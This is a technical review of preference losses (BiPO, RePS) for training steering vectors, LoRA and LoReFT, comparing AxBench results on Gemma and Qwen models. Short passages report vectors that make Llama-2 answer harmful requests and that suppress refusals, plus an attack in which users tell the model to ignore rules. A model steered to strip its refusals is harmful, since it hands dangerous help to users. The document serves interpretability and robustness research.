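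- DPO should gain more from a short spell of likelihood training beforehand when the parameters are a randomly initialised prompt or prefix than when they are a LoRA.
- If a task needs new attention patterns, switching the loss shouldn't rescue a prefix, but switching to LoRA on the query and key matrices should help.
- Chosen responses should lose probability less often in concept steering than in training on pairs of similar refusals, whatever the family.

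## How preference losses for steering differ from one another

BiPO and RePS, the two preference losses built for steering, both use the ability to scale and reverse a steering vector after training. But RePS scores three to twelve times as high as BiPO on the AxBench concepts.

### BiPO trains a vector in both directions

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, trained steering vectors on the probabilities of complete responses after finding a fault in vectors computed by averaging. In the usual averaging method, contrastive activation addition, the model reads a multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter of the wanted answer and once by the other letter. The vector is the difference between the hidden states at the two letters, averaged over many questions. Cao and colleagues took a question about secretly keeping buried gold,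 appended the letter for keeping it, applied the averaged vector, and let Llama-2-7B-chat continue. The model advised against claiming the gold. The hidden state at the letter was evidently a poor predictor of what the model would write next.

Write $D(v)$ for DPO's bracket $\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$ when the vector $v$ is added to the hidden states at one layer. Bi-directional preference optimisation, or BiPO, has the loss

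$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BiPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(d\,\beta\, D(d\,v)\big)$$

where $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Training starts from $v = 0$, and each update draws a small batch of pairs and one value of $d$. If $d = +1$, the loss is ordinary DPO with the vector added. If $d = -1$, the vector is subtracted and the sign in front swaps the two responses, so the reversed vector has to favour the rejected one. The optimiser then adjusts $v$, and the next batch gets a new sign.

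The random sign has little effect while the vector is small. For a small vector, $D(v)$ is roughly a linear term plus a quadratic one, $a \cdot v + q(v)$. The input to the logistic function is then $\beta[a \cdot v + q(v)]$ when $d = +1$ and $\beta[a \cdot v - q(v)]$ when $d = -1$. The linear term is the same in both, so at $v = 0$ both signs give the same gradient as plain DPO. Once the vector is large enough for the quadratic term to matter, the random sign discourages vectors that work in only one direction. Cao and colleagues don't give this expansion, but it fits the two direct tests of the sign.

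### The original tests and their DPO baselines

Cao and colleagues trained on 300 to 700 examples per behaviour, mainly with Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed a trait such as power-seeking. BiPO moved these ratings over a wider range than the averaged vectors did. The largest difference was on harmful requests, where adding the BiPO vector raised the share that Llama-2 answered from 0 to 73 per cent, while two kinds of averaged vector left it at 0. Adding or subtracting the four persona vectors changed Llama-2's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most half a percentage point.

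The paper's DPO baseline is a rank-8 LoRA trained on the power-seeking pairs. When Cao and colleagues scaled and reversed it, its ratings covered a much narrower range than the vector's. But the LoRA and the vector differ in method family as well as loss. The LoRA was also trained for only 2 epochs, compared with 20 for the vector, and its training never involved reversal.

In the conference version, Cao and colleagues used a fairer baseline. They trained the same kind of vector with the sign fixed at $+1$, which makes the loss DPO.

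| Trait | Training | Factor −2 | No steering | Factor +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | One direction (DPO) | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.66 |
| Power-seeking | Both directions (BiPO) | 1.08 | 1.67 | 2.88 |
| Wealth-seeking | One direction (DPO) | 1.25 | 1.46 | 2.50 |
| Wealth-seeking | Both directions (BiPO) | 1.14 | 1.46 | 2.59 |

The one-directional vector keeps 78 per cent of BiPO's range for power-seeking and 86 per cent for wealth-seeking, and it can be reversed even though it was not trained for that. Training in the second direction helps, but most of the effect comes from DPO.

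### BiPO vectors on Gemini

In 2025, Turner and Kurzeja reported "largely negative" results from their Google DeepMind team's trial of BiPO vectors on Gemini 1.5. The team trained on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised multiple-choice accuracy by 16 percentage points, compared with 4 points from putting the same questions in the prompt and 17.8 from a rank-1 LoRA in every layer.

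With the second version of Gemini 1.5, the vector raised accuracy from 75 to 92.6 per cent, but the prompt now reached 95 per cent and the LoRA at least 95. The vector also made free-form answers slightly worse. An apparent improvement on a second benchmark, HaluEval, came from reversed answer labels, and the team came to doubt whether multiple-choice TruthfulQA measures truthfulness at all.

Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that BiPO is less effective on production-sized models, but the figures support a narrower conclusion. The vector's gain over the unsteered model was about as large on the second version as on the first, and the project ended because prompting had caught up. Size alone also doesn't seem to prevent BiPO from working. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used it to make Llama-3.1 models with 8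 and 70 billion parameters seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user, and found the middle layers most effective.

The Gemini team also compared BiPO with plain DPO over a range of vector sizes. The two methods performed similarly, and the team recommended DPO as the simpler choice.

### RePS removes the reference from the margin

Reference-free preference steering, or RePS, is the loss that Wu and colleagues built for concept steering. It has a positive half, with the vector added, and a negative half, with the vector's direction removed. The positive half compares average log-probabilities per token, as SimPO does, but puts a weight on the chosen response:

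$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{\lvert y_w \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{\lvert y_l \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

$$\beta^{+} = \max\big(\log p(y_l \mid x) - \log p(y_w \mid x),\ 1\big)$$

Here $p$ is the backbone without the vector. The weight grows as the chosen response becomes less probable under the backbone relative to the rejected one. The loss omits SimPO's margin $\gamma$. The name "reference-free" is only partly accurate, because $\beta^{+}$ depends on the backbone's probabilities. Computing them still requires running each response through the unsteered model once, as in DPO with a frozen backbone.

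In the negative half, the two responses swap roles and the hidden state loses whatever it contains in the direction of the vector $w$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the edit deletes a positive component along $w$ and leaves a negative one unchanged. BiPO trains the reversed vector to produce the opposite behaviour, which makes sense for power-seeking but less sense for biochemistry, because mentioning enzymes has no opposite. RePS requires only that the model answer normally once the direction is removed. The weight for this objective, $\beta^{-}$, is $\beta^{+}$ with the responses swapped, and it equals 1 when the chosen response is improbable. The full loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^{+}) - \log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$.

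LoRA and LoReFT have no single direction to delete, so for them the negative half uses a negative steering factor, much as BiPO does.

RePS also varies the strength of the vector during training. Each update draws a steering factor from the even numbers from 2 to 20 for Gemma-2 vectors, or from 0.2 to 2.0 for LoRA and LoReFT. Wu and colleagues found that trained vectors were about 20 to 30 long, much shorter than a typical hidden state, and chose factors to make up the difference.

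### A worked example

In the invented pair from the first section, the chosen response had 50 tokens and a total log-probability of −150, and the rejected response had 40 tokens and a total of −40. The weight is therefore $\beta^{+} = -40 + 150 = 110$, and it stays constant throughout training because the backbone never changes. Adaptation A raised the chosen response's total log-probability by 20, and adaptation B lowered the rejected response's by 20.

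| Model | Chosen, per token | Rejected, per token | $\Delta^{+}$ | Positive half of the RePS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | −3.0 | −1.0 | −329 | 329 |
| Adaptation A | −2.6 | −1.0 | −285 | 285 |
| Adaptation B | −3.0 | −1.5 | −328.5 | 328.5 |

For the backbone, $\Delta^{+} = 110 \times (-3) + 1 = -329$. Adaptation A improves the loss by 44 and B by 0.5, whereas DPO scored the two equally.

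If deleting one untrained direction hardly affects the model, the negative half starts at $\Delta^{-} = -1 + 3 = 2$. Its loss is then 0.13 and its gradient weight 0.12, so it contributes very little at first.

### How close RePS comes to a likelihood loss

A loss of 329 suggests that something other than an ordinary comparison is going on. Wu and colleagues don't compare RePS with a weighted likelihood loss, so what follows is an inference from their printed formula. When $\Delta^{+}$ is very negative, $-\log\sigma(\Delta^{+})$ is practically equal to $-\Delta^{+}$. For this pair, the positive half becomes

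$$110 \times \Big(\!-\tfrac{1}{50}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\Big) + \tfrac{1}{40}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

The first term is the likelihood loss per token, multiplied by 110. The second weakly penalizes the rejected response. One unit of log-probability has a weight of 2.2 for the chosen response and 0.025 for the rejected response, a ratio of 88 to 1.

Training won't bring this pair back into the range where the comparison matters. If the chosen response improves to −1 per token, the rejected response would have to fall to −110 per token for $\Delta^{+}$ to reach zero. That is far below the score of about −12.5 for a uniform guess over Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens. So the gradient weight stays near 1, and the loss keeps raising the likelihood of the chosen response, as the likelihood loss would.

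The factor of 110 matters less than it looks. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which cancels most of any constant multiplier. Differences between pairs remain, so a pair with a gap of 110 counts eleven times as much as one with a gap of 10. The weight also undoes much of the length normalisation. If both responses were twice as long but just as surprising per token, $\beta^{+}$ would double to 220, and the chosen response's total log-probability would again count for 2.2 per unit.

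The paper's appendix on the reward supports the direction of this argument but doesn't work out how large $\beta^{+}$ gets. It describes the RePS reward as a weighted version of SimPO's, notes that the chosen response is usually far less probable, and concludes that $\beta^{-}$ is generally 1 while $\beta^{+}$ increases the weight on the steered response. The argument depends on the weight being a difference of total log-probabilities, as the appendix defines it. If an implementation used per-token averages instead, the weight in this example would be 2, $\Delta^{+}$ would start at −5, and the two responses would count for 0.04 and 0.025 per unit, so the loss would actually compare them. When the backbone assigns both responses about the same probability, $\beta^{+}$ is 1 with either totals or averages, and RePS reduces to SimPO without a margin.

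### BiPO against RePS on AxBench

Wu and colleagues trained both losses on the same 72 pairs per concept and searched the same grid of learning rates, batch sizes, epochs and dropout rates for each. The scores are AxBench steering scores. Each column gives the Gemma-2 model and the layer its concepts came from.

| Family | Loss | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
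| Steering vector | BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Steering vector | RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| LoRA | BiPO | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.188 |
| LoRA | RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| LoReFT | BiPO | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.084 |
| LoReFT | RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 |

BiPO did so badly that Wu and colleagues left it out of their Gemma-3 experiments. A simple difference of averages scored 0.297 in the first column, above the BiPO vector, whereas in the original paper BiPO had beaten averaged vectors on every persona. But Cao and colleagues' judge rated only the trait, while AxBench also requires a fluent and relevant answer. The target behaviours differ too, since a power-seeking reply is much less strange than one that describes a fixed asset as an enzyme.

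Wu and colleagues blame the reference model. They hypothesise that BiPO encourages the model to keep the chosen response near its original probability, which makes training fail when the original model would almost never show the desired behaviour. DPO's formula contains no direct penalty for moving away from that probability, but its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. In the worked example, the chosen response becomes as likely as the rejected one only after the log-probability gap has changed by 110. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is a margin of 11, where the gradient weight is about 30,000 times smaller than at the start. DPO also rewards a vector that acts like adaptation B as much as one that acts like A.

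The difference in results between BiPO and RePS could also come from how they were trained. BiPO used a fixed factor of 1, while RePS sampled factors that average 11 for vectors. AdamW moves each coordinate of the vector by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so the shift in the hidden states could grow about eleven times as fast under RePS. The chosen settings widened this difference, because on the 2B model the BiPO vector got 72 updates and the RePS vector got 216, both at a learning rate of 0.04. For fairness, Wu and colleagues also sampled factors for the likelihood loss, but they did not do so for BiPO. They write that they picked BiPO's factors to optimise its performance, but they do not show the alternatives. The tuning may also have slightly favoured RePS, because it used three concepts selected by how RePS vectors behaved on them.

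This could explain much of the gap for steering vectors, but it is a poor explanation for the other two families. For LoRA and LoReFT, RePS's factors average 1.1, about the same as BiPO's. On the 2B model, BiPO's LoRA had 144 updates at a learning rate of 0.04 and RePS's had 72 at 0.08, so the number of updates times the learning rate was the same for both. BiPO still scored only 0.149, while RePS scored 0.798. Training at one strength doesn't severely hurt LoReFT either. In the earlier *AxBench* experiments, which used a likelihood loss and no factor sampling, it scored 0.701 in the first column, and Wu and colleagues got 0.768 with sampling. On the 9B model, the earlier scores were higher.

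The form of the loss therefore probably accounts for most of the difference for LoRA and LoReFT, and for some unknown part of it for vectors. The near-equivalence with a likelihood loss also supports this, since a vector trained with the plain likelihood loss scores 0.663 in the first column, much closer to RePS than to BiPO.

### Which ingredients have been tested alone

| Ingredient | Test that changes only this | Result |
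|---|---|---|
| Random sign in BiPO | Cao and colleagues, two traits on Llama-2 | Wider range, by 28% and 16% |
| Random sign in BiPO | Turner and Kurzeja, Gemini 1.5 | Similar to plain DPO |
| Factor sampling | Wu and colleagues, tuning runs with and without it | Scores vary much less between settings |
| Negative half of RePS | Wu and colleagues, tuning runs without it | Worse, but no figures given |
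| Deleting the direction instead of reversing it | None | – |
| Removing the reference from the margin | None | – |
| Length normalisation | None | – |
| The weight $\beta^{+}$ | None | – |

The result for factor sampling concerns stability. If scores vary less across settings, a small search is more likely to find a good setting, but lower variation doesn't show how much the best score improves. Nobody has published BiPO results with sampled factors.

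LoRA and LoReFT don't delete the direction, so deletion can't explain their results. It may matter for suppressing a behaviour. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering* (Bao, 2026) reports that RePS vectors scored 75 to 84 out of 100 for suppressing refusals in three models, while difference-in-means vectors scored 6 to 23. But the two methods also differ in many other ways.

RePS differs from DPO in the last three rows, and Wu and colleagues changed all three at once. Running BiPO with factors from 2 to 20 and RePS with $\beta^{+}$ fixed at 1 would take little compute and would separate the main explanations for RePS's advantage. If RePS scored as badly as BiPO with $\beta^{+}$ fixed, the weight would be responsible for the advantage, which would then come more from imitating the chosen response than from comparing it with the rejected one.

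## Experiments that cross the loss with the family: steering vectors, LoRA and LoReFT

RePS is the first preference loss that is competitive with the likelihood loss on AxBench, so it allows a proper test of whether which loss works better depends on the method family. Wu and colleagues trained steering vectors, LoRA and LoReFT with each loss on the same concepts. RePS scored higher for steering vectors and LoRA on every model, but it improved LoReFT's scores only a little and sometimes lowered them.

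### Thousands of small training runs

Each vector, LoRA or LoReFT is trained for a single concept. The Gemma-2 experiments alone cover 2,000 concepts in four lists of 500, so three families and two losses require 12,000 runs. RePS takes five to eight minutes per concept, so its 6,000 runs take 500 to 800 hours. Because their computing power was limited, Wu and colleagues used one random seed throughout and cut the list to 100 concepts for the larger Gemma-3 models.

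In each run, the model processes one of the 72 instructions with the trainable part switched on and assigns probabilities to the written responses. The likelihood loss uses only the chosen response, while RePS uses both. AdamW then adjusts the added parameters, and each update uses a newly sampled steering factor. Both losses are trained with this sampling, which makes the likelihood loss stronger than in the original AxBench experiments.

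| Model | Concepts | Layer of the vector | Layers of LoRA and LoReFT | Longest response | Search runs per loss and family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Two lists of 500 | 10 or 20 | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 128 tokens | 72 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Two lists of 500 | 20 or 31 | 12, 20, 31, 39 | 128 tokens | 72 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 22 | 14, 18, 22, 26 | 768 tokens | 168 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 24 | 20, 24, 28, 32 | 768 tokens | 168 |

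The steering vector has rank 1, while LoRA and LoReFT have rank 4. On Gemma-2, the two concept lists are called "layer 10" and "layer 20" after the layers their concepts came from. The vector is applied at the layer each list is named after, while LoRA and LoReFT use the same four layers for both lists. Switching lists therefore changes both the concepts and the layer for the vector, but only the concepts for LoRA and LoReFT.

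The search covered batch size, learning rate, number of epochs and dropout rate, as well as several layers for vectors. For a given model, every loss had the same options and the same number of runs. The search compared settings on three concepts.

The scores come from the May 2025 preprint. Wu and colleagues make the same claims in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS later that year. The steering table on Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* still listed the preprint's scores for RePS vectors in April 2026.

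### RePS helps vectors and LoRA about equally

Each cell gives the AxBench steering score under the likelihood loss, then under RePS, with the gain in brackets.

| Setting | Steering vector | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.663 → 0.756 (+0.093) | 0.710 → 0.798 (+0.088) | 0.768 → 0.758 (−0.010) |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.568 → 0.606 (+0.038) | 0.723 → 0.793 (+0.070) | 0.790 → 0.805 (+0.015) |
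| 9B, layer 20 | 0.788 → 0.892 (+0.104) | 0.578 → 0.631 (+0.053) | 0.722 → 0.757 (+0.035) |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.580 → 0.624 (+0.044) | 0.549 → 0.633 (+0.084) | 0.725 → 0.759 (+0.034) |
| **Mean, Gemma-2** | **+0.070** | **+0.074** | **+0.019** |
| 12B | 1.219 → 1.230 (+0.011) | 0.943 → 0.950 (+0.007) | 0.714 → 0.651 (−0.063) |
| 27B | 1.228 → 1.269 (+0.041) | 0.974 → 0.982 (+0.008) | 0.129 → 0.436 (+0.307) |

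The largest gain in the table, 0.307, is the least trustworthy and shows little about the losses, because both runs failed. LoReFT on the 27B model scored 0.129 with the likelihood loss and 0.436 with RePS, both far below LoReFT on the 2B model. Wu and colleagues report these scores in their main table, but they say in an appendix that they excluded this combination because reasonable performance would take an impractical number of tuning runs, and they list no settings for it.

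On Gemma-2, RePS improves the average likelihood score by 11 per cent for the vector, 12 per cent for LoRA and 2 per cent for LoReFT. The gains for the vector and LoRA are similar, although on the 2B model LoRA has at least 30 times as many parameters as the vector if it adapts the attention output matrix, and nearly 350 times as many if it adapts all seven matrices. LoReFT gains much less, with about 32 times as many parameters as the vector. The number of trainable parameters therefore doesn't predict the gain. This counts against the cancellation argument for pairing a small parametrisation with a preference loss, though that argument was already weak for these data.

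The vector's gain is about 0.10 at the earlier layer of each Gemma-2 model and about 0.04 at the later one. LoRA, which stays in the same layers, shows no such pattern. Tuning could be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues searched for settings at layers 7, 9 and 10 for the 2B vector and at layers 16, 20 and 24 for the 9B vector, then reused the winning settings at layers 20 and 31, respectively. They did not run a separate search for either loss at the later layers, and settings that suit a preference loss at layer 10 may suit it less well at layer 20.

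### When the choice of loss changes the best family

For the 2B model at layer 10, the best family depends on the loss. With the likelihood loss, LoReFT ranks first, LoRA second and the steering vector last. With RePS, LoRA ranks first, and LoReFT and the vector are nearly tied behind it.

At 9B, layer 20, the steering vector scores highest under both losses, followed by LoReFT and then LoRA, with gaps of at least 0.066 between adjacent methods. Changing the loss also leaves the order unchanged at 2B, layer 20, and on both Gemma-3 models. At 9B, layer 31, LoReFT leads under both losses while the vector and LoRA swap places, but those two differ by only 0.009 under RePS.

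The loss rarely changes how the families rank, mainly because scores differ more between families than between losses. On the 12B model, switching from LoRA to the steering vector adds about 0.28 to the score, while switching from the likelihood loss to RePS adds about 0.01. The steering vector has the fewest parameters and scores highest on both Gemma-3 models under both losses. On Gemma-2, it scores highest only at layer 20 of the 9B model.

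The vector's lead on Gemma-3 may partly reflect how Wu and colleagues tuned the families. They tried the vector in seven layers and kept the best, while LoRA and LoReFT had a fixed set of four. The learning rates for LoRA and LoReFT may also have been too high at 12B. An appendix lists a second grid for the two families on Gemma-3, with rates of 0.001 to 0.01, because lower rates were needed for good performance. The rates reported for LoRA at 27B come from this grid, but those for LoRA and LoReFT at 12B, 0.04 and 0.08, come from the original one. Even with a lower rate, LoRA at 27B still finished almost 0.3 behind the vector. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search might improve the results for LoRA and LoReFT.

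The fixed rank could have hurt LoReFT too. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares representation fine-tuning at ranks 1, 4 and 8 on ten tasks, in four settings. Going from rank 1 to rank 4 raised the average accuracy from 76.8 to 80.8 per cent in one setting, but lowered it from 84.9 to 67.0 in another and from 65.1 to 55.6 in a third. LoRA at rank 8 stayed within two points of LoRA at rank 1 throughout. If LoReFT is this sensitive to rank on Gemma as well, its results at rank 4 are a poor guide to its best performance. Comparing the two losses at rank 4 is still fair, unless they work best at different ranks.

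### How much of the gap could be noise

Wu and colleagues found that repeated runs differed by up to 0.05, apparently on their small tuning set. An average over 500 concepts should vary less if the errors on different concepts are independent.

A later experiment gives a better idea of the noise. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares a shift adapter, which adds a learned offset, with a rank-8 LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts for Gemma-2-2B. The shift adapter scored 0.867 and the LoRA 0.914, a difference of −0.047 with an uncertainty interval from −0.072 to −0.021, or roughly ±0.025. Three seeds gave differences of −0.05, −0.06 and −0.04. The scores aren't comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, because responses were limited to 64 tokens and the test instructions were different, but the interval should be roughly as wide for their results.

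By that standard, the mean gains of 0.070 and 0.074 on Gemma-2 are well above the noise, and LoReFT's changes of −0.010 and +0.015 on the 2B model are well within it. With 100 concepts instead of 500, the interval would be $\sqrt{5}$ times as wide, or about ±0.057. Every Gemma-3 gain for the vector and LoRA is smaller than that, and LoReFT's fall of 0.063 at 12B is only slightly larger.

Whether the better loss depends on the family is a question about differences between gains, and these are noisier still. Averaged over the four Gemma-2 settings, the vector gains 0.051 more than LoReFT, and LoRA gains 0.055 more. If the errors were independent, the noise in such an average would be about 0.018 in each direction:

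$$0.025 \times \sqrt{2} \,/\, \sqrt{4} \approx 0.018$$

The difference between LoReFT and the other two methods is therefore probably not due to which concepts happened to be on the lists. The 0.004 difference between the vector and LoRA is negligible.

This calculation leaves out the tuning, which is the larger source of uncertainty. One search chose the settings for both lists of a Gemma-2 model, so an unlucky choice would shift both results together. Two studies trained LoReFT with the likelihood loss on the same benchmark, and their results show how much the settings can matter.

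| Setting | Likelihood, original AxBench experiments | Likelihood, RePS experiments | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.701 | 0.768 | 0.758 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.722 | 0.790 | 0.805 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.777 | 0.722 | 0.757 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.764 | 0.725 | 0.759 |

The two likelihood scores differ by 0.04 to 0.07, about as much as RePS adds for the other families. Only the later experiments sampled steering factors, but that can't fully explain the difference, since the later scores are higher on the 2B model and lower on the 9B model. With the better likelihood score in each row, the gains from RePS become −0.010, +0.015, −0.020 and −0.005, so LoReFT has no advantage from the preference loss.

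For vectors and LoRA, the consistency of the results is more convincing than any single score. Each loss had eight separate searches, one for each combination of the two families and four models, and RePS did better in all eight comparisons. If the two losses were equally good and the searches independent, this would happen once in 256 times. The consistency doesn't rule out a bias that affects all eight comparisons.

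### Possible biases towards RePS

The choice of the three tuning concepts may have introduced a bias. Wu and colleagues drew ten concepts at random, trained a RePS vector for each, and kept the three whose scores rose and fell most like the average as the steering factor changed. This favours concepts on which RePS vectors behave typically, but not necessarily those on which they do well. If the selection had a large effect, the vector should benefit more than LoRA, and it doesn't.

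The length of training also differed. On the 2B model, the chosen settings gave the likelihood vector 36 updates and the RePS vector 216. Each RePS update also processes both responses twice, once for each half of the loss, so the RePS vector had about twelve times as many passes through the model. The search also tried longer training for the likelihood loss, but the shortest did best. LoRA on the 9B model had 108 updates under the likelihood loss and only 36 under RePS, and RePS still gained 0.053 and 0.084, so longer training does not explain the gains in general.

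RePS also trains on the 72 ordinary answers, which the likelihood loss doesn't use. A fair test of whether comparing responses helps would include these answers in the likelihood training, for instance by training the model to produce them when the vector is applied with a negative factor. This would copy the negative half of RePS without comparing any responses. Since RePS did worse without its negative half, that half could account for some of the advantage.

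The positive half of RePS may also be little more than a weighted likelihood loss on these pairs. The gains in the table would then reflect the combined effect of the weighting, the weak penalty on ordinary answers and the negative half. They wouldn't show that training a model to compare two responses works better than training it to imitate one.

### Why LoReFT might be different

The simplest explanation, a score ceiling, may hold for LoReFT on the 2B model at layer 10, but it doesn't fit the 9B results at layer 20. On the 2B model, LoReFT already reaches 0.768 with the likelihood loss, and no method in the experiment exceeds 0.805, so it may have little left to gain. On the 9B model, the steering vector starts highest of the three families, at 0.788, and still gains the most, while LoRA starts lowest, at 0.578, and gains only half as much.

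The negative half of RePS deletes a direction only for the steering vector, not for LoRA or LoReFT. This difference probably doesn't matter much, because LoRA's results resemble the vector's more than LoReFT's.

LoReFT is also the only one of the three that doesn't act on the generated tokens. A preference loss may help less when the trained parameters can't act on the response directly. However, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained steering vectors that act only on prompt tokens, and these still did better with a preference loss, so the position of the edit can't be a sufficient explanation.

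LoReFT's edit also depends on the steering factor in an unusual way. At a factor of 1, it replaces the hidden state's coordinates along the chosen directions with the target coordinates. At a factor of 2, it overshoots the target by the original distance, and at −1 it moves the coordinates the same distance away from the target. RePS trains LoReFT to produce the concept at factors from 0.2 to 2 and ordinary text at the corresponding negative factors, all with the same target. This may be harder to learn than the equivalent task for a steering vector, whose effect simply grows with the factor. The likelihood loss trains LoReFT only at positive factors. Nobody has tested this explanation, but training LoReFT with only the positive half of RePS would be an easy check.

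### A better recipe halves the advantage

How much a preference loss adds to a vector also depends on how the steering factor is trained. Bao and colleagues trained vectors for two of the Gemma-2 settings and for Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model from Alibaba. Their main change was to train the factor together with the vector, which removes the need to choose a factor for each concept afterwards.

They write the shift as $\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the factor and $v$ the direction. They want training to keep the shift at a useful size as the model's width $n$ grows, with both $\alpha$ and $v$ contributing to each change. They show that this requires the learning rates of $\alpha$ and $v$ to be inversely proportional. In practice they start $v$ with entries of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\alpha$ at a multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ ($\sqrt{n}$ is 48 for Gemma-2-2B), and tune the multiple once for each model.

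All the rows below concern vectors that act on every token. The Gemma scores for fixed and sampled factors come from earlier work, and the Qwen scores cover 100 concepts.

| Loss | Steering factor in training | 2B, layer 10 | 9B, layer 20 | Qwen 32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Fixed at 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
| Likelihood | Sampled | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Preference (RePS) | Sampled | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
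| Likelihood | Trained | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Preference (SimPO type) | Trained | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |

The preference loss adds 0.093, 0.104 and 0.149 with sampled factors, and 0.033, 0.065 and 0.063 with trained factors, about half as much on average. On Gemma, the preference scores hardly change, so the gap narrows almost entirely because of higher scores from likelihood training. Some of the apparent effect of the loss in Wu and colleagues' experiments may therefore come from how well each loss works with random factors.

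In the first row, the most extreme case, a likelihood vector trained at a fixed factor of 1 scores 0.072 on the 2B model. Sampling the factor raises this to 0.663, a gain more than six times as large as the gain from switching to RePS. BiPO, a DPO-type loss, scored 0.199 for the same vector, also with a fixed factor of 1. This is higher than the likelihood loss's 0.072, though the two scores come from different studies with different tuning. The fixed factor could well account for most of BiPO's poor result with vectors.

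All of Wu and colleagues' scores come from Gemma models. On Qwen, RePS leads by 0.149 with the original kind of vector, so its advantage isn't limited to Gemma. The training data also differed, because Bao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write both the ordinary responses and the ones with the concept. By the cancellation argument, using the same model for both should help a preference loss. The large gain on Qwen fits this prediction, but the small gains with trained factors don't, and no experiment changes only the model that writes the responses.

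The higher steering scores come with a drawback that AxBench doesn't measure. Bao and colleagues applied their vectors while the models answered shortened versions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. They used vectors with trained factors and averaged the results over 50 concepts.

| Model | MMLU: unsteered, likelihood, preference | GSM8K: unsteered, likelihood, preference |
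|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.0, 41.5, 37.8 | 79.0, 10.7, 5.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.0, 54.2, 41.3 | 93.0, 8.6, 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0, 41.1, 39.2 | 97.0, 6.6, 6.9 |

Both losses nearly destroy the model's arithmetic when the vector acts on every token. The preference loss does more damage to general knowledge on all three models, by up to 13 points at 9B, but preference-trained vectors were the most resistant to prompts asking the model to leave the concept out. The preference loss seems to produce a stronger intervention, which brings in the concept more reliably but interferes more with everything else. Someone who needs the model to keep its other abilities could reasonably choose the likelihood loss despite its lower AxBench score.

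### Removing a concept with a negated vector

A vector trained to bring in a concept can be subtracted to keep the concept out. Wu and colleagues tested this by rewriting the instructions to ask for the concept and applying the vector with a negative factor. The score is again a harmonic mean from 0 to 2, but the concept mark $c$ becomes $2 - c$, so a response gets full marks for leaving the concept out while still answering fluently.

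A repeat of the test used 20 rules, such as answering only in Spanish or including at least four hashtags. In the hardest version, the user demands the forbidden format and tells the model to ignore any instruction against it.

| Test | Loss | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts | Likelihood | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
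| AxBench concepts | RePS | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Rules | Likelihood | 1.083 | 1.005 | 1.198 | 1.030 | 1.041 | 0.969 |
| Rules | RePS | 1.039 | 0.983 | 1.124 | 0.960 | 1.104 | 0.960 |
| Rules, under attack | Likelihood | 0.750 | 0.428 | 0.873 | 0.542 | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Rules, under attack | RePS | 0.808 | 0.557 | 0.952 | 0.518 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

When suppressing AxBench concepts, the likelihood loss is slightly ahead in all four Gemma-2 settings, and RePS is ahead by about 0.1 on both Gemma-3 models. This reverses the pattern for adding concepts, where RePS was clearly ahead on Gemma-2 and barely ahead on Gemma-3. On the rules without an attack, the likelihood loss does better in five of six settings, including the 27B model, so RePS doesn't consistently get better at suppression as models grow. The scores on this test are somewhat optimistic because it was also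 used to choose the steering factors for the attack. Under attack, RePS does better in five of six settings, by 0.142 on the 12B model, but with only 20 rules, a few of them can change the result.

The likelihood loss does surprisingly well, given that it doesn't train for suppression and RePS does. This may be because the negative half of RePS deletes the vector's direction from the hidden state, whereas the test subtracts a multiple of the vector. Deletion only removes the component along the vector, but subtraction can make that component negative, and neither loss trains the vector for that. The one-directional vectors of Cao and colleagues also worked in reverse without being trained to, so reversibility seems to come largely from the additive form of the intervention.

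Without an attack, a system prompt that forbids the concept scores between 1.258 and 1.447, higher than both kinds of vector. Under attack, it scores at most 0.427 on the 12B model and 0.275 on the 27B model, well below either vector. Robustness therefore depends much more on the choice between a prompt and a vector than on the choice between losses.

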